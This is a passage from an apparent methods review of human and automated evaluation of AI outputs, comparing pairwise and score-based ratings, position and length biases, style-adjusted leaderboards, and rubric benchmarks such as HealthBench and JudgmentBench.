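A difference between formats matters more if it affects AI systems trained on the judgments. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on scores and another on comparisons, using judgments from GPT-3.5-Turbo because there were too few human judgments. Alpaca-7B then wrote 64 responses to each of 553 new instructions, and the researchers kept each reward model's highest-rated response to each instruction. People compared these responses with those of an older OpenAI model. The table gives the gain in win rate, in percentage points, over a response chosen at random from the 64.

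| How people judged | Reward model trained on scores | Reward model trained on comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| By comparing | +5.3 | +11.2 |
| By scoring | +5.0 | +4.3 |

The researchers conclude that evaluation favours whichever format supplied the training data. The human results support this only for comparisons. Training on comparisons did better when people compared outputs, but when people scored them, the difference was 0.7 points. That is far too small to be meaningful with 553 instructions, where a single win rate has a margin of error of roughly four points.

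The pattern was clearer when GPT-3.5-Turbo was the judge. With another type of reward model, the version trained on scores led by 47.7% to 42.0% when the judge gave scores, and the version trained on comparisons led by 47.3% to 43.9% when the judge compared responses. The effect remained when the scores were converted into choices before training so that both versions learned in the same way. But GPT-3.5-Turbo also produced the training data, so each version could have learned the judge's tendencies in one format and benefited when evaluated in that format. When the researchers used the selected responses to retrain Alpaca, the differences shrank to about one percentage point in each direction.

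The human results still give developers who train on comparisons a reason to also evaluate with scores. The same responses gained 11.2 points when people compared them and 4.3 when people scored them. Ties could explain part of that gap. They counted as half a win, which pulls win rates towards 50%, and they were probably more common with scores.

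## What raters notice and overlook when outputs are shown together

Hsee's experiments suggest that some qualities are easier to judge by comparison. A rater who sees the two paracetamol answers together can easily notice that the short one lacks the polished one's warning about cold remedies. Raters can also spot contradictions between outputs. One answer sets the daily limit at 4 grams and the other at 6, so even a rater who doesn't know the limit can tell that at least one is wrong.

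Showing a second output draws raters' attention to the differences between the two, whether or not those differences matter. The polished answer is longer and better laid out, which a rater can see before reading it. Raters pay less attention to what the two answers share. If both gave the limit as 6 grams, comparing them would not hint at a mistake, and a rater who only had to pick the better answer would have little reason to look for one.

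### Translations judged singly and in pairs

In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) had professional translators judge news translations under three protocols. In the first, translators saw one translation at a time, marked every error, and labelled each error by type and as minor or major. The second was the same task with two translations of the same text side by side. In the third, translators only said whether two translations were about the same or one was better or much better. The same three people judged each translation under all three protocols.

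| | One at a time, marking errors | Side by side, marking errors | Side by side, choosing only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on the better translation, Chinese–English (alpha) | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Agreement on the better translation, English–German (alpha) | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Shared errors marked in both translations, Chinese–English | 27% | 68% | – |
| Shared errors marked in both translations, English–German | 45% | 79% | – |
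| Ties, Chinese–English | 7% | 17% | 19% |
| Ties, English–German | 7% | 12% | 16% |
| Time per translation, compared with the first protocol | – | about 20% more | about 60% less |

Agreement was low throughout, and only side-by-side error marking in English–German raised it much. Showing translations side by side had a far larger effect on how translators treated shared errors. When two translations contain the same faulty words, a fair rater marks both or neither. But when Chinese–English translators worked on one translation at a time, they marked both copies of such an error only 27% of the time. Otherwise they marked just one, which made the other translation look better by accident. This helps explain why that protocol produced so few ties.

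Seeing both copies at once does not explain the whole increase. Consistency also rose between translations that never appeared on the same screen, from 27% to 47% for Chinese–English and from 46% to 64% for English–German. Song and colleagues suggest that comparing translations sharpened the translators' standards in general. But they collected the one-at-a-time judgments in 2023, for another purpose, and the side-by-side ones in 2024, so the translators' extra year of practice could have had the same effect.

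Side-by-side marking also changed which errors people found. In Chinese–English, the total number of marks fell from 13,275 to 9,779. Style marks dropped by more than half, from 3,865 to 1,728, while major accuracy errors rose from 2,120 to 3,027. Some of these had been marked in the first round as a different type of error. But in a sample of 50 segments from one system, many of the accuracy errors had not been marked at all in the first round. Seeing a second translation with a different meaning probably prompts the translator to check the Chinese original, just as seeing the two paracetamol limits might prompt a rater to check a reference book. In English–German, the number of major accuracy errors hardly changed.

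Choosing the better translation was the cheapest of the three protocols, and all three ranked the systems the same way in all five Chinese–English system pairs and four of the five English–German ones. However, raters agreed more on these choices when the passages were short. For English–German segments of about 11 words, alpha was 0.31 for choosing and 0.19 for marking errors one translation at a time. For segments of about 129 words, it was 0.16 and 0.23, respectively. Many chatbot answers are longer than that, so the advantage of side-by-side choice on single sentences may not carry over to them.

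### Up to four translations on one screen

In the larger of their two experiments, Zouhar and colleagues had professional translators judge English–Japanese translations by nine AI systems and one human, showing them one, two, three or four translations at a time. The translators marked errors and scored each translation from 0 to 100. Each translator saw all the translations of a given document in the same layout. The average scores and gaps in the table are calculated from each system's published score.

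| Translations on the screen | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per segment | 77.8 | 55.4 | 53.7 | 59.3 |
| Seconds per marked error | 40.5 | 42.2 | 35.3 | 38.2 |
| Errors marked per segment | 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Average difference between two raters, in points | 20.0 | 19.0 | 17.0 | 19.0 |
| Average difference between a rater's own repeated scores | 9.7 | 14.1 | 10.5 | 8.4 |
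| Average score | 72.9 | 79.7 | 76.9 | 76.8 |
| Gap between the best and worst systems | 22.4 | 17.5 | 18.7 | 16.5 |
| Stability of the ranking (1 is best) | 0.802 | 0.786 | 0.813 | 0.797 |

Zouhar and colleagues recommend showing three translations together. That layout cut the time per segment by 31% and brought different raters' scores closest together. Showing several translations at once should save time because raters read the source text only once. For social media posts, though, three translations took about as long per segment as one (55.7 seconds against 55.4).

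Raters saved time partly by marking fewer errors. The time per marked error fell by only 13%. If raters had worked at this faster rate but still marked 1.9 errors per segment, each segment would have taken about 67 seconds rather than 54. Song's translators made fewer marks side by side but found more of the serious errors, so a lower count can be an improvement. Zouhar and colleagues report only the total number of marked errors, so it is unclear whether their raters skipped quibbles or missed real mistakes.

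Showing three translations together also brought raters' scores closer to each other, but it did not make raters any better at telling systems apart. The average difference between raters fell by 15%, while the gap between the best and worst systems fell by 17%, because scores were higher and closer together overall. The stability of the ranking hardly changed. Raters were clearly less consistent with their own earlier scores when they saw two translations, and with three or four their consistency was within the margin of error of the one-translation result.

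One result favours showing more translations at once. The professional human translation ranked fifth when raters saw one translation at a time and third when they saw three or four. If it was better than most of the machine translations, raters judged it more accurately when they saw it beside others. The strongest argument for showing three at once is still that it produced about equally stable rankings in less time.

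### Position on the screen

Raters may favour whichever output they read first, or the one on the left, but Zouhar and colleagues found very little difference between the scores of translations in different positions. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) reports that answer A won 49.94% of the 137,293 votes that had a winner on compar:IA, the French comparison site. But the published data are balanced by construction, so this is weak evidence that voters ignore position.

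Automated judges can be far more sensitive to order. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) describes a test in which four judges chose between two summaries, once in each order. In 24% to 53% of pairs, they picked the same position both times, and therefore a different summary. In *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation*, Agrawal and Mamidi (2026) found that one model from Perplexity leaned towards the first text when judging humour and towards the second when judging helpfulness.

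The usual remedy for position bias is to randomise the order. Suppose A would win 60% of votes against B if position had no effect, and voters pick the left-hand output 60% of the time when two outputs are equally good. Under the Bradley–Terry model, A wins 69% of the votes when it is on the left and 50% when it is on the right, so with random order it wins 59.6% overall. If voters instead picked the left-hand output 80% of the time between equals, A would still win overall, but with only 56.5%. Random order thus turns the bias into noise, and a stronger bias means the ranking needs more votes.

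Randomizing the order of outputs does not remove position bias from individual votes. In training, a developer may have only one vote for each pair of outputs. Position will have decided some of those votes, and the reward model will be trained on them as if they reflected quality. Collecting a second vote on each pair with the order reversed exposes the doubtful cases but doubles the cost.

### Length and layout

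Raters tend to prefer the longer of two answers. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a chat application whose users occasionally compare two replies. Users preferred a reply 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens (word fragments) longer than the other, and 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter. They also tended to prefer replies that took longer to load, perhaps because they saw the wait as a sign of careful thought.

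*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected votes on models that ten AI agents had trained. The longer answer won 72% of 999 votes. It won 57% when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other answer, and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long. But some of these models wrote very short answers. One in five answers from the lowest-rated model had fewer than 150 characters. Voters who preferred a longer answer may simply have wanted a complete reply.

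The compar:IA votes allow a finer breakdown. Zilinskas and colleagues estimated how each feature was related to winning after accounting for which model wrote the answer and for the other features they measured. Between otherwise even answers, one standard deviation more of a feature went with these win rates:

| Feature | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Variety of vocabulary | 53.9% |
| Bold text | 52.6% |
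| Length | 52.0% |

Length mattered much more among short answers (59.1%) than among long ones (51.5%). That pattern is more consistent with voters wanting enough information than with voters always wanting more text. For bold text, the figure was 53.7% when people voted after one question and 50.8% when they voted after several. People who ask several questions may differ from those who stop after one, so this doesn't prove that longer conversations make formatting less persuasive.

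Raters may choose long, well-organised answers because those answers are better, and vote data alone can't separate the effect of quality from that of length and formatting. Controlled tests on people are few and small. Wu and Aji's crowd raters clearly favoured the longer of two correct answers, but the longer one could also have contained more information. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), two people each compared 30 pairs of responses from a test of style bias and chose the response with headings, bullets and bold text 57% of the time. With only 60 verdicts, that result is consistent with no preference. Four of five automated judges chose the formatted response almost every time.

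A direct test of formatting would show voters identical wording with and without it. Length is harder to isolate, because adding words usually adds content. One approach is to reverse the usual link between length and quality by making the better output the shorter one, as the next section describes for legal texts.

### What style adjustment does to a leaderboard

Leaderboards try to remove these effects statistically. LMSYS (2024), the group that then ran Chatbot Arena, introduced a version of its ranking that controls for length, headings, bold text and lists. It has been the site's default since May 2025. The method adds a term to the Bradley–Terry model:

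P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B + γx))

Here x is the difference in style between the two answers and γ measures how strongly votes follow that difference. Each style feature has its own x and γ. For length, as Arena explains, x is based on the difference divided by the total, (L_A − L_B) / (L_A + L_B). Answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by only 0.02 on this measure, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. The software then rescales x so that its standard deviation is 1, and estimates γ and the models' scores together from the votes.

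In 2024, Arena's γ for length was 0.249. Suppose A wins 60% of its votes against B, and A's answers are always one standard deviation longer. The gap between their scores is 0.41 without the adjustment and 0.41 − 0.25 = 0.16 with it, so the adjusted scores predict that A would win only 54% of votes if the answers were equally long. The votes between A and B can't be used to test this prediction, because A's answers were always longer. The estimate of γ comes from other votes, and the method assumes that length has the same effect in every vote.

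That assumption is doubtful, because the estimates differ between collections of votes. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* gives 0.238 for length, close to the earlier figure, in a later model that also included tone and emoji. *RSI Arena* gives 0.17 for length in the first round of voting and 0.39 in the second, though with wide margins of error. The γ for lists was only 0.03 on Arena in 2024, but 0.29 and 0.22 in the two *RSI Arena* rounds.

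The adjustment can change a ranking drastically. On compar:IA's live leaderboard in July 2026, turning it on moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th. In the first round of *RSI Arena*, a reference model from NVIDIA led the best agent-trained model by 21 points before the adjustment, and the two were level after it.

A ranking that changes this much is not necessarily more accurate. Zilinskas and colleagues compared compar:IA rankings with seven tests of AI capability that don't depend on votes. Adjusting for formatting made the rankings agree slightly less with all seven tests, though every difference was within the margin of error. On the broadest test, the correlation was 0.717 before the adjustment, 0.703 after adjusting for formatting, and 0.635 after also adjusting for length and language. These tests don't measure everything users value, and they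 didn't cover some of the models whose ranks changed most. Still, the results don't support treating the adjusted ranking as the true one. The researchers recommend publishing both the adjusted and unadjusted rankings.

Adjusting for length can take away credit that an answer deserves. The polished paracetamol answer needs extra words to warn about cold remedies, and a voter may prefer it for that warning, but the adjustment treats those words like any others. It also doesn't correct for the false limit of 6 grams, because that error doesn't make the answer longer.

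The second round of *RSI Arena* shows how hard it is to remove the effect of length from the results. After receiving the votes on its first model, the agent running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash trained a new one, whose median answer was 508 tokens instead of 61. The first model's length-adjusted score was 207 points below the NVIDIA model's, and the new model's was 35 below. Either the longer answers were much better, or the adjustment removed only part of the advantage of length.

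### Strong and weak neighbours

When raters score several outputs together, a mediocre one may look worse beside an excellent one. Zouhar and colleagues measured this by comparing scores for the same system on screens with stronger and weaker neighbours. Stronger neighbours lowered a score by about half a point out of 100 on average, and by 1.4 points at most, depending on the layout and the measure. They also suspected that raters who found an error in one translation would find it more easily in similar ones, lowering the scores of outputs that resembled their neighbours. That effect averaged only 0.2 points and changed direction between layouts.

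The true contrast effect may be somewhat larger, because a neighbouring output's strength appears to be measured from the raters' own scores. A rater in a generous mood would score every output on the screen higher, which would hide some of the contrast.

Half a point is much less than the gap between good and bad systems, but some systems adjacent in the ranking were closer than that. When raters saw three translations at once, two systems averaged 76.1 and 76.0. If the higher-scoring one had always appeared beside the strongest competitors, contrast alone could have reversed their order. Choosing the group for each screen at random, as Zouhar and colleagues did, gives every system a similar mix of competitors over many screens. Each individual score still depends on the other outputs shown with it, so a score from a screen full of strong outputs is a poor basis for a fixed pass mark.

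### Whether comparing amplifies surface preferences

If a second output draws attention to visible differences, surface features might influence comparisons more than separate scores. Two studies found this in automated judges. In one of them, *The Comparative Trap*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2025) tested five language models on 319 pairs in which one output followed the instructions and the other only looked good. All five picked the right output less often, by 2 to 16 percentage points, when they compared the two than when they scored each separately. On ordinary pairs, four of the five did better when comparing.

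Jeong and colleagues also read the explanations behind 100 wrong verdicts from comparisons. In 64 of them, the judge correctly described the outputs' weaknesses but still chose the wrong output. Having a judge write comments on each output separately before comparing them raised the accuracy of one small model, Llama 3.1, from 49% to 71%, but made almost no difference to GPT-4o, which was already at 86%.

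Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, took pairs of responses and rewrote the one an AI judge had liked less, making it more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The judge then reversed its preference in about 35% of cases when it compared the two responses directly, but in only 9% when it scored them separately. Both studies used older models, so the exact figures may not hold for current judges.

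Ties probably explain some of that gap. On another set of responses, which Tripathi and colleagues had matched for quality, separate scores were identical in 85% to 93% of cases, while comparisons tied in only 2% to 7%. A judge that gives nearly everything the same score will rarely prefer the flattering response, but it will also miss many real differences between outputs.

The same thing can happen when a rater's taste for style never changes. If two outputs are equally good but attractive formatting raises the perceived quality of one by 0.5 on the latent scale, the formatted output wins a forced choice 64% of the time. If the typical rater from the earlier example scores both outputs from 1 to 5, the formatted one scores higher 50% of the time, lower 24% and the same 26%. Counting each tie as half a win gives 63%, almost the same as in the forced choice, but counting only wins would make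 comparison appear to amplify the bias.

No study has shown anything comparable for people judging AI outputs. Jeong and colleagues cite psychological research from the 1970s in which people simplified complex decisions by attending to only part of the information, but that research did not compare pairwise choices with separate scores for AI text. Hosking and colleagues showed that crowdworkers miss more errors when the writing is assertive, but they did not vary the rating format. In Bansal and colleagues' data, length had no clear effect in either format, though all the responses were short and came from one model.

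Unlike the automated judges, Song's translators called more ties when they saw translations together, and in Chinese–English they marked fewer style errors and more serious errors of meaning. These professionals had to mark errors in both texts in the second protocol, which makes it hard to choose on appearance alone. A visitor to a public leaderboard doesn't have to mark errors and may not read either answer to the end. To find out whether comparing makes such voters more susceptible to style, researchers could randomly assign them to compare or score plain and formatted versions of the same answers, and count ties the same way for both groups.

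## Scoring against a rubric

Marking errors made translators look for particular faults, and a rubric similarly directs raters' attention for any kind of output. It lists in advance what a good answer should contain or avoid, and the rater checks the answer against one item at a time.

### Items, weights and the total

Most items are yes-or-no questions with points attached. The points are positive for something the answer should contain and negative for something it should not. The usual score is

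score = points earned / highest possible total

Here is a five-item rubric for the paracetamol question:

| Item | Points | Short answer | Polished answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the right single dose | +2 | 2 | 2 |
| Gives the right spacing between doses | +2 | 2 | 2 |
| Warns that cold remedies may contain paracetamol | +3 | 0 | 3 |
| Explains what the drug does to the liver | +2 | 0 | 2 |
| Gives a daily limit above 4 grams | −4 | 0 | −4 |
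| Total, out of 9 | | 4 (44%) | 5 (56%) |

The polished answer scores higher. If the author changes the last weight to −8 because the error could put someone in hospital, the polished answer falls to 1 point (11%) and the short one scores higher, even though the raters' verdicts on the items are the same.

This rubric also awards no points for giving the right daily limit, though it deducts points for a wrong one, so an answer that never mentioned a limit could score as well as the short answer. Adding a 3-point criterion, "Gives the daily limit as 4 grams," would put the short answer ahead by 7 to 5, even with the original deduction.

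Adding up points lets small merits make up for a serious fault. With the original weights, the cold-remedy warning and the liver explanation together outweigh the false limit. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, gives no credit to an answer that meets fewer than 10 of its 30 items. This rules out answers that cover too little, but it counts a dangerous failure the same as any other. *OfficeTown* (2026), a test of AI agents on office work, labels failures as critical if they make the work essentially unusable.

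### What the data look like

A rater gives each output one number in a pointwise rating, but 12 verdicts with a 12-item rubric. The rubrics in JudgmentBench, the legal test described below, have 2 to 26 items, with a median of 12, so its 1,539 rubric scores required roughly 20,000 item judgments.

Twelve verdicts on one output contain less evidence than 12 independent ones. If the errors in n items have an average correlation of r, they average out only as well as the errors in

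n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent items. With 12 items and a correlation of 0.3, that is 2.8 items. Verdicts can also be correlated for a good reason, since a careful answer tends to get many things right.

Some rubric items overlap because the author has asked nearly the same question twice. This doubles the weight of one quality, even if the author didn't intend it. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) counts such duplication as a fault, along with missing qualities and irrelevant items.

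Ties are common when a rubric is short. Five equally weighted items allow only six totals. If two answers both have a 70% chance of meeting each item, they tie 27% of the time on five items and 18% on 12. Unequal weights break some of these ties, but the winner then depends on the author's choice of weights.

Total scores also depend on who wrote the rubric. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) compared three machine-written rubrics for each of a set of programming tasks. All three sets of rubrics averaged about 10.4 items and divided the weight between broad aspects of quality in almost the same way. Yet scores for the same code varied about four times as much between rubrics as between repeated judgments with one rubric (standard deviations of 0.081 and 0.020). People repeat their own judgments less exactly than automated judges usually do,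 so the ratio would probably be smaller for human raters.

### HealthBench and other rubric benchmarks

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is the main example of a rubric benchmark. An AI model writes the next reply in each of 5,000 health conversations, and each reply is scored against a rubric. The rubric items cover such things as facts to include and technical jargon to avoid (HTN, *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems*, 2025). According to *Dissecting HealthBench*, 262 physicians from 60 countries developed the 48,562 items. The median conversation has 11 items, and weights run from −10 to +10.

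Physicians wrote most HealthBench items for one conversation each, but 34 "consensus" items apply to many. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used 41,180 HealthBench items to grade 3,474 of Google's AI search summaries. About 85% of those items were specific to one conversation, and 30% described content to avoid. Normally, a language model checks responses against the items, and physicians' verdicts are used to test the model's grading.

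Other professions now have similar benchmarks. *PRBench* (2025) covers law and finance and weights items on the same scale as HealthBench. Each item must test only one thing and contain everything a rater needs to score it. One item deducts points for discussing an irrelevant section of the US tax code. *Xpertbench*'s (2026) pool of experts includes holders of 183 legal qualifications and 163 medical licences. Longer answers have more chances to meet an item, so length can affect scores here too. *InclusionMed* (2026) reports a length-adjusted score for HealthBench Professional, a version built on clinicians' own queries.

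Rubric items need checking even when experts write them. For *PRBench*, a second expert reviewed each rubric and accepted 93.9% of the items as valid. For *OfficeTown*, 71 experts reviewed 32,274 items and made 3,842 recommendations to edit, remove, merge or split them, about one for every eight items. An item can also seem sensible but not fit a particular response. In *RAR^2* (2026), experts decided that 13% to 15% of items should not count for the response they were scoring.

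### How far raters agree on single items

OpenAI had physicians apply the 34 shared items to AI replies. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed the resulting 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians. A case was one reply checked against one item, and usually two physicians judged it. They disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Counting pairs of physicians instead, 78% agreed, but both would often have said "met" by chance, because physicians gave that verdict 77% of the time:

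κ = (0.780 − 0.646) / (1 − 0.646) = 0.38

The same figures imply that a second physician agreed about 86% of the time when the first judged an item met, but only about 52% of the time when the first judged it not met. The "not met" verdicts, which a developer would use to decide what to fix, are therefore less reliable.

OpenAI's report, which Borgohain and Mariathas cite, puts agreement between physicians at 55% to 75%. That range probably refers to macro F1, which weights "met" and "not met" equally. The figures above give a macro F1 of about 69%.

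The physician's identity accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so differences in strictness between physicians mattered little. The item accounted for 15.8%, since some items are easier to meet than others. Borgohain and Mariathas's model has no separate term for the case, so the other 81.8% includes real differences between replies that met an item and replies that did not. They describe all of it as noise specific to each case, which overstates the noise. Judging by the disagreement rate, about 23 of the 81.8 points are differences that physicians agreed on, and the rest is disagreement.

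Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases when context was missing or the wording was ambiguous, compared with 13.2% when nothing was uncertain and 13.4% when the medical question itself was unsettled. Giving raters the missing facts about the patient may therefore reduce disagreement, though this factor explained only about 3% of the variation. No physician judged the same case twice, so nobody knows how much of the disagreement comes from individual inconsistency.

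Two physicians agreed much more closely in *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, reaching a kappa of 0.897 on 197 test items based on HealthBench. However, the researchers had discarded five other items because their rubrics conflicted, and two people may share habits that a group of 186 people does not.

Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, measured agreement on a wider range of items. Three people made 2,443 item judgments on replies from AI models, some of which had been told to answer in a role, such as cardiologist. Kappa between the human raters was 0.619. The researchers broke the results down by kind of item only for agreement between each person and an automated judge:

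| What the items checked | Kappa with the automated judge, three people |
|---|---|
| Fits the assigned role | 0.83, 0.77, 0.77 |
| Shows expert depth | 0.76, 0.78, 0.76 |
| Invents no unsupported details | 0.59, 0.49, 0.63 |
| Has a suitable tone and genre | 0.36, 0.38, 0.54 |
| Keeps a consistent style | 0.51, 0.06, 0.25 |

The human raters also agreed weakly with one another on tone and consistent style. They agreed most on whether a reply fit its assigned role, even though that is partly a matter of style too. Ji and colleagues suggest that the role gave raters something definite to compare the reply with. An item such as "uses a suitable tone" might therefore work better if it specified the audience and gave an example of a phrase to avoid.

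However, clearer wording does not guarantee better verdicts. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying rubrics made automated judges agree more with one another but no more with people.

Long rubrics can also produce high raw agreement but low agreement after correcting for chance. In *Exposía* (2026), two instructors graded students' research proposals on 36 items and the students' reviews of each other's work on 24. The instructors' weighted agreement was 0.787, but Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.198, partly because most work got nearly the same grade on many items. On the proposals, the instructors agreed least about content, such as the motivation and the method.

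### When a general impression colours every item

A rater who likes an answer overall may give it the benefit of the doubt on one item after another, which psychologists call the halo effect. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) defines it as a correlation among a rater's separate scores beyond what real quality explains. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) traces the evidence for it in human raters to a 1920 study by Edward Thorndike.

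The threshold model shows how much a halo effect can change a total score. Suppose an answer is exactly borderline on each of 12 items, so an impartial rater marks each one "met" half the time, for an average total of six. If a single good overall impression raises perceived quality by half a standard deviation on every item, the chance of "met" rises to 69% and the average total to 8.3. An equally strong bad impression lowers the average total to 3.7.

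Splitting a judgment into items therefore only partly protects ratings from the influence of confident or polished writing. A halo effect may be one reason the crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study missed more factual errors in assertive text.

One way to reduce the halo effect is to judge each item separately. When Sunkavalli had language models score each quality of an essay in a separate request, the effect fell by half. Unlike a model given separate requests, a person remembers the answer from one item to the next. The closest equivalent would be to have different people check different items, though each of them would still have to read the whole answer.

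### Missing qualities and the author's priorities

Suppose a third paracetamol answer met all four positive items and gave the correct daily limit, but then advised a double dose for a bad headache. It would score 100%, because none of the rubric's five items covers that mistake. A rater who noticed the danger would have nowhere to record it. Rubric writers can add a general item for other serious errors, but each rater must then decide what counts as serious, much as in an overall rating.

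A rubric's scores also reflect its writer's priorities. *GAPS* (2025) criticises HealthBench because the benchmark's items and weights lack a transparent reason for putting one element above another and are not tied to the strength of the medical evidence. *GAPS* instead generates its items from clinical guidelines, so they can be traced to a source. But guideline writers have priorities too, and a guideline on drug doses may include little about how to talk to a frightened patient.

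### Testing rubrics against comparisons

Yang and colleagues built *JudgmentBench*, released in May 2026, to test rubrics and pairwise comparisons on the same work. They took 30 tasks from a private collection belonging to Harvey, a legal AI company. One task is to write a client a checklist for closing a share purchase, and another is to identify the weaknesses in an opponent's motion. Legal experts had written a rubric for each task, and other experts had reviewed it.

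Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, wrote the outputs at three levels: intermediate, good and excellent. Its instructions differed only in how much analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgment and nuance they requested. The researchers deliberately kept the levels close in quality. As a judge, GPT-5.4 preferred the excellent output to the good one in only 69 of 100 trials.

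The 51 lawyers had a median of 10 years' experience. For each task, a lawyer received three outputs, one at each level, and either scored them all against the rubric or chose the better output in each of the three possible pairs, with no ties allowed. The method alternated from task to task, and no lawyer used both on the same task. To compare the two methods, the researchers counted the output with more rubric points as the winner of each pair and a tie as half a win.

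| | Comparing | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments | 1,530 | 1,539 |
| Pairs in the intended order | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Median time per judgment, in minutes | 1.92 | 4.73 |

Comparing outputs directly recovered the intended order more often than scoring them against a rubric, and took less than half the time. The gap was 12.7 percentage points, with a margin of error from 6.7 to 18.6, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Rubric scores put pairs in the intended order only slightly more often than random guessing.

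### Why the correlations are so far apart

The gap looks much larger in the rank correlations than in the percentages. With three levels and no ties, a task's correlation can take only four values. It is 1 for the intended order, 0.5 when two neighbouring levels swap places, −0.5 when the best level drops to last or the worst rises to first, and −1 for a complete reversal. The size of the differences doesn't affect it, so average scores of 14.0, 14.1 and 14.2 for intermediate, good and excellent give a correlation of 1, while 14.1, 14.2 and 14.0 give −0.5.

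The researchers also combined all the lawyers' judgments on each task before calculating the task's correlation, with an average of 17 comparisons for each pair of levels. If a single comparison has a 66.9% chance of being right, a majority of 17 independent ones is right 93% of the time. If the chance is 54.2%, the majority is right 64% of the time. Combining the judgments therefore widens a 13-point gap to 29 points.

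The actual results were similar. Across 30 tasks with three pairs of levels each, the combined comparisons put 82 of the 90 pairs in the intended order, and the average rubric scores put 51 in that order. These figures are relevant to someone who can afford a large panel for every task, but 66.9% and 54.2% are more relevant to someone who will collect one judgment per pair.

### Reversing which output was longer

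In the original test, the higher-level output was also the longer one in 99.3% of pairs, so length could have influenced many of the lawyers' choices. They can't have picked the longer output every time, though, because they matched the intended order only 66.9% of the time.

To test this, Yang and colleagues had 12 of the lawyers repeat 300 comparisons using a rewritten version of the good or intermediate output. The model made this version longer than the excellent output by about as much as the original had been shorter. The excellent output won 70.3% of the original comparisons but only 43.7% of the new ones.

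The researchers separated the effect of length with a simple model, in which L is the advantage of being longer and Q is everything else that favours the excellent output:

before: 50% + Q + L = 70.3%

after: 50% + Q − L = 43.7%

This gives L = 13.3 points and Q = 7.0 points. Length accounts for about two thirds of the original 20.3-point advantage, with a margin of error from roughly 44% to 94%. If the outputs were equally long, the excellent one would win 57.0% of the time. If length accounts for the same share in the full set of comparisons, the 66.9% would fall to about 56%, close to the 54.2% for rubrics.

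That doesn't prove the two protocols are equally good. The researchers reversed the lengths only for comparisons, and rubric scores might have fallen too, since longer outputs have room to meet more items. The lawyers may also have had good reasons to prefer the new outputs, because a model that has to write more may add useful analysis. And in the original comparisons, the size of the length gap made little difference. Lawyers chose the higher-level output 64.0% of the time when the gap was smallest and 65.7% when it was largest.

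### These rubrics or all rubrics

The item scores show where the rubrics lost information. For every item that awarded points, the researchers compared the scores of outputs from different levels:

| Levels compared | Higher level scored more | Same | Higher level scored less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent and good | 13.3% | 75.7% | 11.1% |
| Good and intermediate | 13.1% | 75.2% | 11.7% |
| Excellent and intermediate | 14.1% | 75.4% | 10.5% |

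Three quarters of the comparisons were ties. This alone is not a fault, because an item that 85% of outputs meet will produce about that share of ties whatever the outputs' levels. The more serious weakness is that when scores differed, the higher-level output got the higher score only 53% to 57% of the time.

The rubric items may have concentrated on the wrong qualities. Yang and colleagues examined 84 items from five of the rubrics and found that 80% matched one of the six qualities they had varied, mostly completeness. If the excellent outputs were better mainly in depth, precision or nuance, few items could have measured the difference. The problem would then be these particular rubrics, and better ones might work as well as comparing outputs.

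Experienced lawyers may also recognise qualities, such as persuasive force, that every rubric would miss because nobody can list them in advance. The study can't separate these explanations because it used only one rubric for each task. The outputs are public, so other researchers could write new rubrics for them and see whether the scores improve.

The lawyers' results hardly changed when negative points were left out, so negative points do not explain those results. They did matter when GPT-5.4 applied the rubrics. On average, it awarded excellent outputs more points than intermediate ones (10.3 compared with 9.4), but it also deducted more from them (3.0 compared with 1.9). Deducting points for each occurrence of a fault can penalise an output for containing more material.

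The intended order may be a poor measure of legal quality. Lawyers with up to seven years' experience chose the higher-level output in about 74% of comparisons, but those with 20 years or more did so in only 55.7%. The senior group had only seven lawyers, and they may have worked less carefully. They may also have valued qualities that the instructions to the model did not produce.

### What a rubric can do that a choice can't

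If a lawyer says only that she prefers output B, the developer doesn't learn why. A completed rubric shows which items B met and which it failed, so a colleague can dispute a particular verdict or weight. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, argues that this makes evaluation easier to interpret, harder to distort and more useful for improving a model. The evidence on halo effects is a reason to doubt that rubrics are harder to distort, but a separate item at least makes raters answer a question they might otherwise skip. Hosking and colleagues found that people's overall preferences gave too little weight to factual errors and inconsistency. A rubric author who worries about those problems can assign more points to the items that check for them.

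Rubrics can also measure an output against an absolute standard, which comparisons between outputs can't. An answer that gives the wrong daily limit for paracetamol fails the rubric's item on dosage, even if the other answers are worse. A developer can apply the same rubric to next year's model and see which failures remain, as long as the items are still hard enough that some models fail them.

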